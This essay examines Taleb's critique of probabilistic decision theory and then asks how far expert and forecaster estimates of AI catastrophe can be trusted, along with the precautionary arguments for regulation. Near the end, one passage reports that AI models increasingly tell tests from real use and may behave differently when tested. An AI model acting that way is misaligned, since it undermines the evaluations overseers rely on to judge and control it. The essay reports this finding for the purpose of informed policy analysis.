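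Standard theory thus had its own protection against the turkey's mistake. Taleb objects that the calculation treats swans like balls drawn from an urn. He calls this the ludic fallacy, the mistake of treating life as a game with known rules. The turkey's days are not independent draws, and the formula leaves out how a black swan would affect anyone. A Bayesian who thinks of these two factors can add them to the model.

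The contrast behind the ludic fallacy predates Taleb, although *Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex, names the fallacy as one of two ideas that seem to be unique to him. In a 1937 passage that Taleb and Pilpel quote, John Maynard Keynes distinguished roulette from the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, about which "we simply do not know".

The review's defense of theory is more persuasive. Its example is two drugs that cure the same disease equally well. The first gives half of all patients a mild headache, and the second kills 0.01 percent of them. A doctor who tries each on 1,000 patients has a 90 percent chance of seeing no deaths from the second drug, and will probably prefer it. The first drug has the better expected value if a death is worse than 5,000 headaches, but the doctor would not think to make this calculation without some reason to suspect a rare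 fatal side effect.

### Is it Knight's uncertainty?

In 2010 the economist Paul Davidson made a different charge, that Taleb's argument is equivalent to Knight's. According to the abstract that MacTutor reprints, Davidson held that Taleb and Knight both think of uncertainty as a limit on what people know, while Keynes thought of it as a feature of the world. On the first view, a war in twenty years may have a definite probability that nobody can find out, but on Keynes's view it has none yet, because people have not made the choices that will decide whether it happens.

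Taleb writes in *On the Plumage of Birds* that Black Swans result from limits on knowledge and are not objective phenomena, which is good evidence for Davidson's view. The 2004 paper is less clear. Taleb and Pilpel define uncertainty as Knight did and describe risk managers as uncertain "in the Knightian sense". But they also consider processes that keep changing unpredictably, which is closer to Keynes.

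In a footnote, Taleb and Pilpel call Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty misleading outside the laboratory, because people don't know beforehand which of the two they face. In Knight's example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can see that he has no table of odds to consult. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, however, had plenty of data and believed they knew the odds. Taleb and Pilpel are warning about uncertainty that looks like risk. They need Knight's distinction to describe this mistake, but their warning adds to the distinction rather than just renaming it.

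### The size of the loss

Rudner's argument and the threshold formula both use a single number for C. Taleb's most useful correction is that C is rarely a single number. In *Real Life Is Not A Casino*, he calls "What is the probability of war?" a meaningless question for assessing risk, because wars vary widely in how much damage they do.

Suppose that if the plant is poisonous, there is a 90 percent chance of a stomach ache, which costs 10, a 9 percent chance of a hospital stay, which costs 1,000, and a 1 percent chance of death, which costs 1,000,000. Someone who considers only the typical case sets C at 10 and gets a threshold of 91 percent, so being 99 percent sure that the plant is safe is enough to eat it. The average cost is 9 + 90 + 10,000, or 10,099, which puts the threshold back at 99.99 percent. About 99 percent of that average comes from the chance of death. If that chance were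 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the average would be only about 1,100.

Jeffrey's approach can handle this, because a scientist can report a probability for each amount of harm. Expected value always allowed for it too. Taleb sharpened this existing idea by showing how large the error can be under fat tails, which he measured by comparing I₁ with I₂.

Taleb also asks people to allow for errors in the probabilities themselves. Suppose a forecaster assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The chance of exceeding 1 falls only from 16 to 14 percent, but the chance of exceeding 6 rises from one in a billion to about one in 63,000. Taleb says that for events this rare, such errors can multiply a probability by more than 10 million. Bayesians already had a method for this, which is to average over the possible values. For a bell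 curve whose standard deviation is uncertain, this usually gives Student's t distribution, which has fat tails.

Taleb says in *Real Life Is Not A Casino* that rare events are mostly less probable but have larger effects, in reply to some reviewers who took him to mean that they are more common than people think. He liked to ask mathematics students whether fatter tails, with the same average and variance, make a quantity more or less likely to exceed one standard deviation. The answer is less likely, and most of them got it wrong. But the most extreme events do become more probable, as the forecaster's error in this example shows, so both descriptions are right about different parts of the distribution.

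### Changing the exposure

Taleb's advice to change f instead of predicting x has a precise counterpart in Savage's older theory, which defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Taleb's f is such a function, so buying insurance or lending less means choosing another act. Taleb grants that payoff functions have been standard in the literature since Luce and Raiffa's work in the 1950s, but he complains that decision theorists saw the difference between x and f without realizing that f is easier to change.

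Economists had partly anticipated this idea. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished "self-protection", such as a burglar alarm, which makes a loss less likely, from "self-insurance", such as a sprinkler system, which makes a loss smaller.

But textbook problems usually begin with a list of acts, and a person who compares only those may never look for a better one. Suppose the woman with the plant can get an antidote that reduces the cost of poisoning from 10,000 to 50. Her threshold falls to 50/51, or about 98 percent, so her 99 percent belief is now enough for her to eat. The expected value of the meal is 0.99 − 0.50, or 0.49, so the antidote is worth buying at any price below that. Without it, she would have to raise her confidence above 99.99 percent, which might take 30,000 meals. The calculation is not new. Taleb's contribution is to make the search for an antidote the first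 step, especially when nobody can improve the estimate of p.

### Survival first

Putting survival first also has a long history. Daniel Bernoulli, whom Taleb and Pilpel credit with an early version of expected utility, proposed in 1738 that the value of wealth to its owner grows with the logarithm of the amount. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so someone who follows Bernoulli will never stake everything, however good the odds.

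In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy published a theory of investment called "safety first". He advised investors to choose a level of loss that would be a disaster and then make it as unlikely as possible. Roy did not assume a bell curve. If m is the average return, d the disastrous return and σ the standard deviation, then

probability of disaster ≤ (σ / (m − d))²

With an average return of 10 percent, a standard deviation of 10 percent and a disastrous loss of 40 percent, the probability of a loss at least that large is at most (10/50)², or 4 percent. Taleb's work on tails shows the weakness of this bound, which is that the investor needs to know the standard deviation. A record without extreme returns can badly understate it, and a power law with an α of 2 or less has no finite standard deviation.

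Taleb takes survival into account when he scores a forecaster. He adds up the gains and losses over time but stops counting once the total falls below a chosen level. Suppose a trader starts with 100 and her results are +10, +10, −130 and +200. Counting all four results, she would end with 190, and she was right three times out of four. But she is bankrupt after the third result, so she never collects the 200. If the last two results had come in the opposite order, she would have survived with 190.

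Taleb puts the principle more strongly in *Skin in the Game*, in a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The intellectual yet idiot*: "Survival comes first, truth, understanding, and science later." James and Rudner asked which errors to risk in the search for truth. Taleb says the search should wait until people are safe, which is a real difference in emphasis from James and Rudner, though not from Roy. His ordering is too simple, however, because people need some true beliefs to know what would kill them.

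### Payoff and probability together

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb tells people to focus on consequences, which they can know, rather than probabilities, which they can't. Yet in *Real Life Is Not A Casino* he writes that what matters is "the pair, probability times payoff", and that the two are inseparable. In his later paper on forecasts, he calls it "highly flawed to separate payoff and probability" when calculating an expected payoff. In his 2012 lecture, he says payoff multiplied by probability is the only foundation for decisions, but ends by calling for a ban on the use of probability.

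The point about inseparability is mathematically sound. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flood, which is equally likely to be one or three meters deep, and the damage is the square of the depth. Multiplying the probability by the damage from a flood of average depth gives 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. The correct expected damage is 0.1 × (1 + 9)/2, or 0.5. But anyone who accepts this reasoning has accepted expected value, and can't claim to have replaced it with a method based only on consequences.

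Taleb can keep most of his advice by treating it as advice for people who cannot do the calculation. As with the barbell, such a person can tell from a dependable limit on losses that she will survive, but not whether the bet is worth making.

He faces the same difficulty over climate change. In *Real Life Is Not A Casino*, he writes that even if the scientists who warn about it were most probably wrong, he would want to leave the planet as we found it, because of the consequences if they were right. This is the threshold argument with a very large C. It works only if the chance that they are right is large enough to justify the cost of the precautions, and Arnauld and Nicole wanted people to apply the same test to thunder.

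## How far estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can be trusted

Some researchers take seriously the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity, because they doubt that people could control machines far more capable than themselves. Arnauld and Nicole could measure the danger of thunder by counting the people it killed, but nobody can measure the danger from AI that way. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to give a usable trend. Any trend would also describe today's systems, while people are worried about future ones.

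Some people argue that we should judge AI by its possible consequences because nobody can trust an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. This could mean that the estimates are imprecise or that they are worthless. If they are only imprecise, they may still be useful, because a rough range is sometimes enough for a decision.

### Asking researchers

The best-known figures come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who surveyed 2,778 people in the fall of 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey had three wordings of the cause, and nobody saw more than one:

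| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is inconsistent with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet people who got the narrower question gave higher answers, as in 2022. The groups are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the narrower wording made people think of a specific danger.

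Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines taking over every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite research in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question came with examples of improbable events.

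Researchers who answered the same question also disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of researchers' answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. When Kauk put the question to 241 language models, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The models' agreement is not independent confirmation, as Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published figures. 18 percent of their explanations included references to surveys, experts or forecasters.

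The results also depend on who answers. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a nearly identical question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

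Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, at the low and high ends. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from the fall of 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

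In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think that asking researchers for such probabilities hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 9 percent for misinformation and 7 percent for jobs. Someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about a smaller harm that is nearly certain, so this result is consistent with a median of 5 percent. Opinion may have changed since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

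Finally, people mean different things by "catastrophe". For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But *Prioritizing risks from AI* explains that an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

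The newest expert panel used a much stricter definition. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, roughly 800 times as many people as the MIT threshold. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert estimates a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and a 1 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, the figures are 2 and 10 percent. Taleb's complaint that "What is the probability of war?" is a meaningless question therefore also applies to asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe without specifying how large it has to be.

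### Five months of argument

Respondents to a survey may spend only a minute on each answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October. About half of the 169 participants were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and could win prizes for good explanations. Because forecasts that run to 2100 can't be scored for decades, the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

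Hadshar and the institute give these medians for AI:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts, who numbered only about 30, thus considered extinction by 2100 eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of discussion changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants and with money at stake, according to the organizers, whom the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) quote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

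The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

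The two sides in the tournament disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, rather than when it would arrive. In a later survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labor, or had transformed the world as much as that would. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from nine times.

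Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters did better than the experts at this task because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may simply have known one another's opinions.

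### What AI did next

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with the forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

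Later forecasters expected faster progress, at least in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, whose median was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because helping is easier than solving a problem alone.

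Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Experts were further off about green technology, for example. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that current trends would continue.

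The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held a particular view about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so they give no reason to side with either the worried or the calm forecasters. Even a strong correlation would not settle the question, because we would still have to assume that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting extinction, and no past case supports that assumption.

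Waiting to see what happens will not help much either. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent gives survival a 99.6 percent chance, and one who puts it at 3 percent gives survival a 97 percent chance. Survival would therefore favor the first forecaster by odds of only about 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favor the second by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to compare the forecasts.

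The check bears on the estimates indirectly. Forecasters in 2026 thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. If forecasters in 2022 reasoned similarly, those who assumed slow progress have a reason to raise their estimates. Some have already revised related forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months both experts and superforecasters came to expect AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040.

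### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates at all. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to people who doubt them. A forecaster could justify an estimate with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, but they argue that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

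An insurer predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

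A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Researchers have no comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop.

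To show why a track record can't help, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same, but never goes below 1 percent. Suppose we grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters follow different rules on only one event in 100, and there G's average score is worse by just

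0.01² / 3 ≈ 0.00003

Over all events, the difference is about 0.0000003. A difference this small can't be distinguished from chance until each forecaster has made roughly a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it takes about a hundred million forecasts.

This is a good objection to relying on total scores, but it is easier to detect overestimates by counting how many of the events happened. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happened. If 1 percent were right each time, the chance of this would be only about 5 percent, so we would have some reason to think her estimates were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that such overestimates are impossible to detect in general, but they are right about AI, because nobody has a list of 300 settled events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

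Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These biases are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They also recommended giving superforecasters more weight than AI experts, but they wrote before the 2025 check, which supports neither group over the other.

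They also point out that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of a wide range of probabilities. Someone who thinks that 0.01 percent and 10 percent are equally likely to be the right figure should report about 5 percent. This is the correct figure for calculating an expected value, though it may seem inflated, because expected value depends on the average of the possible probabilities.

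### Replies

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, soon accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, also replied, arguing that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful and can inform policy. Part of this dispute is beside the point, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. They object that these particular probabilities have no good justification.

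A stronger reply is that a government still relies on a probability even if it refuses to state one. In the earlier example, letting everyone use a new technology made sense only if the chance of disaster was below 5.9 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this kind of judgment when they write that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

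People can make this comparison without an exact figure. In a 2026 survey of national security leaders, IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. But the reply shows only that we need to know which side of a threshold we are on, not that we can learn this from the available estimates. Sunstein could likewise infer probabilities from his dogs' behavior without having any reason to trust those probabilities.

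Another reply is that people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight may still agree that AI deserves more attention. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent for nuclear weapons and 0.0043 percent for causes that don't involve human activity. Their figure for AI was about five times the first and nearly 90 times the second. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Their agreement could still reflect a shared bias.

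A second reader of the essay raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. If an asteroid were heading for the earth, people would try to deflect it, so the chance of a collision depends partly on what they do. A 3 percent estimate for AI could likewise mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but people will probably deal with it. Someone who holds the second view would be wrong to treat the low figure as a reason to do nothing. Williams avoids this ambiguity by stating his condition, but the main question in the 2023 survey did not specify one.

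### What is left of the range

In the tournament and the 2023 survey, the median estimates for extinction, or for something about as bad, range from 0.38 to 10 percent, with some covering the period to 2100 and others having no time limit. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the medians range from about 2 to 12 percent. These are ranges of opinion, and the true probability could lie outside them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters may be overestimating the risk enormously, and no data rule this out.

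A change of wording can double the median estimate, so nobody can claim to know that the risk is 3 percent rather than 6. The evidence also undermines very low estimates that assume AI will remain far less capable than people for decades.

An estimate very close to 0 or 100 percent requires more confidence in an argument than anyone can justify without a tested theory. Suppose a skeptic has an argument that AI could never cause extinction, but accepts a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 3 percent. Her overall estimate should then be 0.03 percent, three times LeCun's upper limit. Someone with an argument that extinction is certain might accept a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 10 percent. His overall estimate should be 91 percent, well below Yampolskiy's.

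But 91 percent is still very high, and the record can't exclude it. By the rule for clean records, four years without a catastrophe since the launch of ChatGPT exclude only a constant yearly risk above about 53 percent, and the risk is unlikely to be constant while the systems keep changing. Forecasts about the near future are easier to test. If there is no regulation or slowdown and humanity is still here in late 2029, that will favor a forecast of 1 percent over Williams's by about 3 to 1.

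The premise that nobody can trust the probabilities is therefore true if it means that nobody can say whether the risk is nearer 0.4 percent or 10 percent. How much this matters depends on the decision. The median estimates of the risk to 2100 and beyond are all above a break-even probability of 0.06 percent, but if the break-even probability is 5.9 percent, some are above it and others below.

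## Judging AI risk by its consequences

Estimates that range from 0.4 to 10 percent are little help with a close decision, but when a disaster would cost far more than preventing it, the decision may not be close. Many people who want early action on AI reason this way. Their argument has five steps:

1. No track record or tested theory tells anyone how probable an AI catastrophe is.
2. The catastrophe could be enormous, and nobody could undo it.
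3. With so large a loss, the break-even probability is very low.
4. The evidence does not show that the probability is below that figure.
5. People should therefore limit their exposure to AI now, without waiting for better estimates.

Step four does not establish that the probability is above the break-even figure. Suppose that figure is 0.06 percent and a skeptic's estimate, after allowing for the chance that she is wrong, is 0.01 percent. Judging by expected value, she should let AI development continue. Under a precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on developers, her estimate isn't enough, because they must show that the risk is that low.

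The argument also depends on the premise that limiting exposure reduces the risk without creating a comparable one. Supporters often leave this premise out, and most of the serious objections concern it.

### Who makes the argument

Taleb and colleagues wrote their 2014 precautionary principle with genetically modified crops in mind, not AI. It would cover AI if the harm from AI could spread worldwide and nobody could reverse it. Such harm is easier to imagine from software than from crops, because people can copy a program around the world in minutes. Others have argued that the principle applies to AI.

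In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) recommends the worst-case rule when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and he calls AI a prime example. He writes that uncertainty about a technology "should not foreclose regulation", but grants that regulation could still be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweighed its uncertain benefits.

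Tokson relies partly on the claim that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. The 2023 survey supports this for at most one of its three wordings, since the other two had medians of 5 percent. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that someone builds AI far more capable than humans, that its goals then conflict with human goals, and that the conflict ends in extinction. If these are 60, 50 and 10 percent, the risk is 3 percent. If each is really half as large, the risk is 0.375 percent. Fairly modest errors in these probabilities can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

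*Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that "the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar" for taking a risk seriously. The principle is sound but incomplete. Taking a risk seriously might mean paying for research or banning a technology, and the bar for a ban should be higher because a ban means giving up more.

Sunstein is more cautious. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He still argues that "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures" against some catastrophes of unknown probability, with AI as one of his examples, and he accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

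He also warns that if we eliminate AI's worst cases, "we will also lose extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He thinks the worst-case rule works best when following it gives up fairly little. If the gains are as large as he says, a complete ban would give up a lot, so his reasoning better supports measures that preserve most of the gains than it supports a ban.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

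Some people argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. The blogger Scott Alexander named this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023).

Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would do, Cowen argued, but it was still good that people went ahead with them. He also thought that people who keep arguing about the future become more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

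Alexander could not tell what the best version of this argument was, so he tried three. In the first, catastrophes that kill everyone are so rare that we should assume a low probability until someone proves otherwise. He asks us to imagine astronomers seeing a starship 100 miles long approaching the earth. We have no past case to judge its danger by, but that is no reason to relax. People can also choose past cases to suit themselves. One person can count a hundred major inventions that didn't kill humanity, while another can count about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. The second list is doubtful as anthropology, but neither list shows which comparison is right for AI.

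In the second version, extinction is one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1 percent. Anyone could reduce that figure to 0.5 percent by thinking of another hundred outcomes. In the third version, a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

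These replies answer the claim that ignorance makes us safe, but they don't address Cowen's remark about pessimism, which is a reason to distrust elaborate stories of doom. If such stories are easy to produce, hearing many of them should not worry us much. This only weakens one kind of evidence for danger, without showing that the danger is small. Another weakness of the fire example is that everyone who looks back on fire belongs to a species that survived it, and no single fire could have killed everyone.

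Alexander is also mistaken in saying that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Suppose we are totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, many people or nobody. Only one of these can happen, so they can't each have a probability of 50 percent. He found the same fault in counting a hundred outcomes. His own estimate of 33 percent for extinction is a judgment based on years of thinking about the question, not on total uncertainty.

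It would be equally wrong to infer that AI will be a disaster just because nobody knows what it will do. The argument from consequences avoids this error only if there is a positive reason to think the danger is real. For AI, such reasons include experts' estimates and the behavior of existing systems.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In practice, governments must decide how much evidence to wait for before acting. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

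Neyman and Pearson described the same choice between two errors, and neither they nor Bengio and colleagues say which error is worse. The report by Bengio and colleagues, for which more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, makes no policy recommendations. According to the argument from consequences, waiting too long is worse because nobody can reverse the result.

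A United Nations scientific panel came closer to that view in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it. The two reports are not independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second. Bengio also argued for action in his own name in September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he put the burden of proof on the leading companies, saying that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions".

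Some developers have already accepted this burden for smaller precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. They did not have to estimate the probability of an attack, because adding safeguards was a much smaller sacrifice than withholding the models would have been.

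Companies can also make "if-then" commitments, promising in advance to take a specific measure if tests find a specific ability. They can then act on a test result, which is far easier to obtain than the probability of a catastrophe. But the commitments depend on the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might never show up in testing. The researchers also warn that finding no risk in tests does not show that the risk is low. Any clean record has this limit, and here the model may have contributed to the record by behaving differently when tested.

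### How bad would it be, and what would caution cost?

Critics can use the first premise to challenge the second. If nobody can say how probable a catastrophe is, perhaps nobody can say how bad it would be either. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that the consequences of AI policies, including doing nothing, are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They add that the harm of extinction depends on people's values. Some people consider that harm unfathomably large because extinction would prevent all future lives.

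The argument holds without counting those future lives. About 8 billion people are alive now, so even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths. Extinction would by definition kill everyone, so the uncertainty is about whether it will happen. But the break-even probability is very low only for the most extreme outcomes, for which the evidence is weakest. For the same precaution against a catastrophe that killed a million people, it would be 8,000 times as high.

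The cost of precaution is a harder problem. Suppose that delaying AI would also delay medical advances, and that a million people would die as a result. If extinction would kill 8 billion, the delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points

How probable extinction has to be therefore depends on how much of the risk the delay removes:

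| Share of the risk that the delay removes | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.0125% |
| One tenth | 0.125% |
| One hundredth | 1.25% |
| One thousandth | 12.5% |

Median estimates of the probability of extinction, or of something about as bad, range from 0.38 to 10 percent. At any of these estimates, a delay is justified if it removes a tenth of the risk, but not if it removes only a thousandth. If it removes a hundredth, whether it is justified depends on which estimate is right. People who say the threshold for precaution is tiny usually assume, without saying so, that the precaution works.

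Restricting the best AI models may not work very well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would help for a few months at most, until similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

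A precaution could even make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize what they call nonproliferation, policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. If most applications rely on a few permitted models, one flaw affects them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation would also let fewer outside researchers study the models. If a restriction raises the risk of extinction, no probability of extinction is high enough to justify it. The same problem arose in the earlier example of a technology that might prevent a famine.

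This objection is strong against some measures, but it isn't a reason to do nothing. Going ahead with the technology also has uncertain consequences, and they could be just as large. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports Sunstein's suspicion that loss aversion makes people notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would give up without it. A company that stands to profit from the technology has a reason to focus on the benefits and overlook the harm.

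### Would the same reasoning forbid too much?

Someone can describe a worst case for nearly every major technology. Sunstein remarks that two standard examples for worst-case reasoning, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now "look badly out of date". Narayanan and Kapoor add cases from computing. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software but later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

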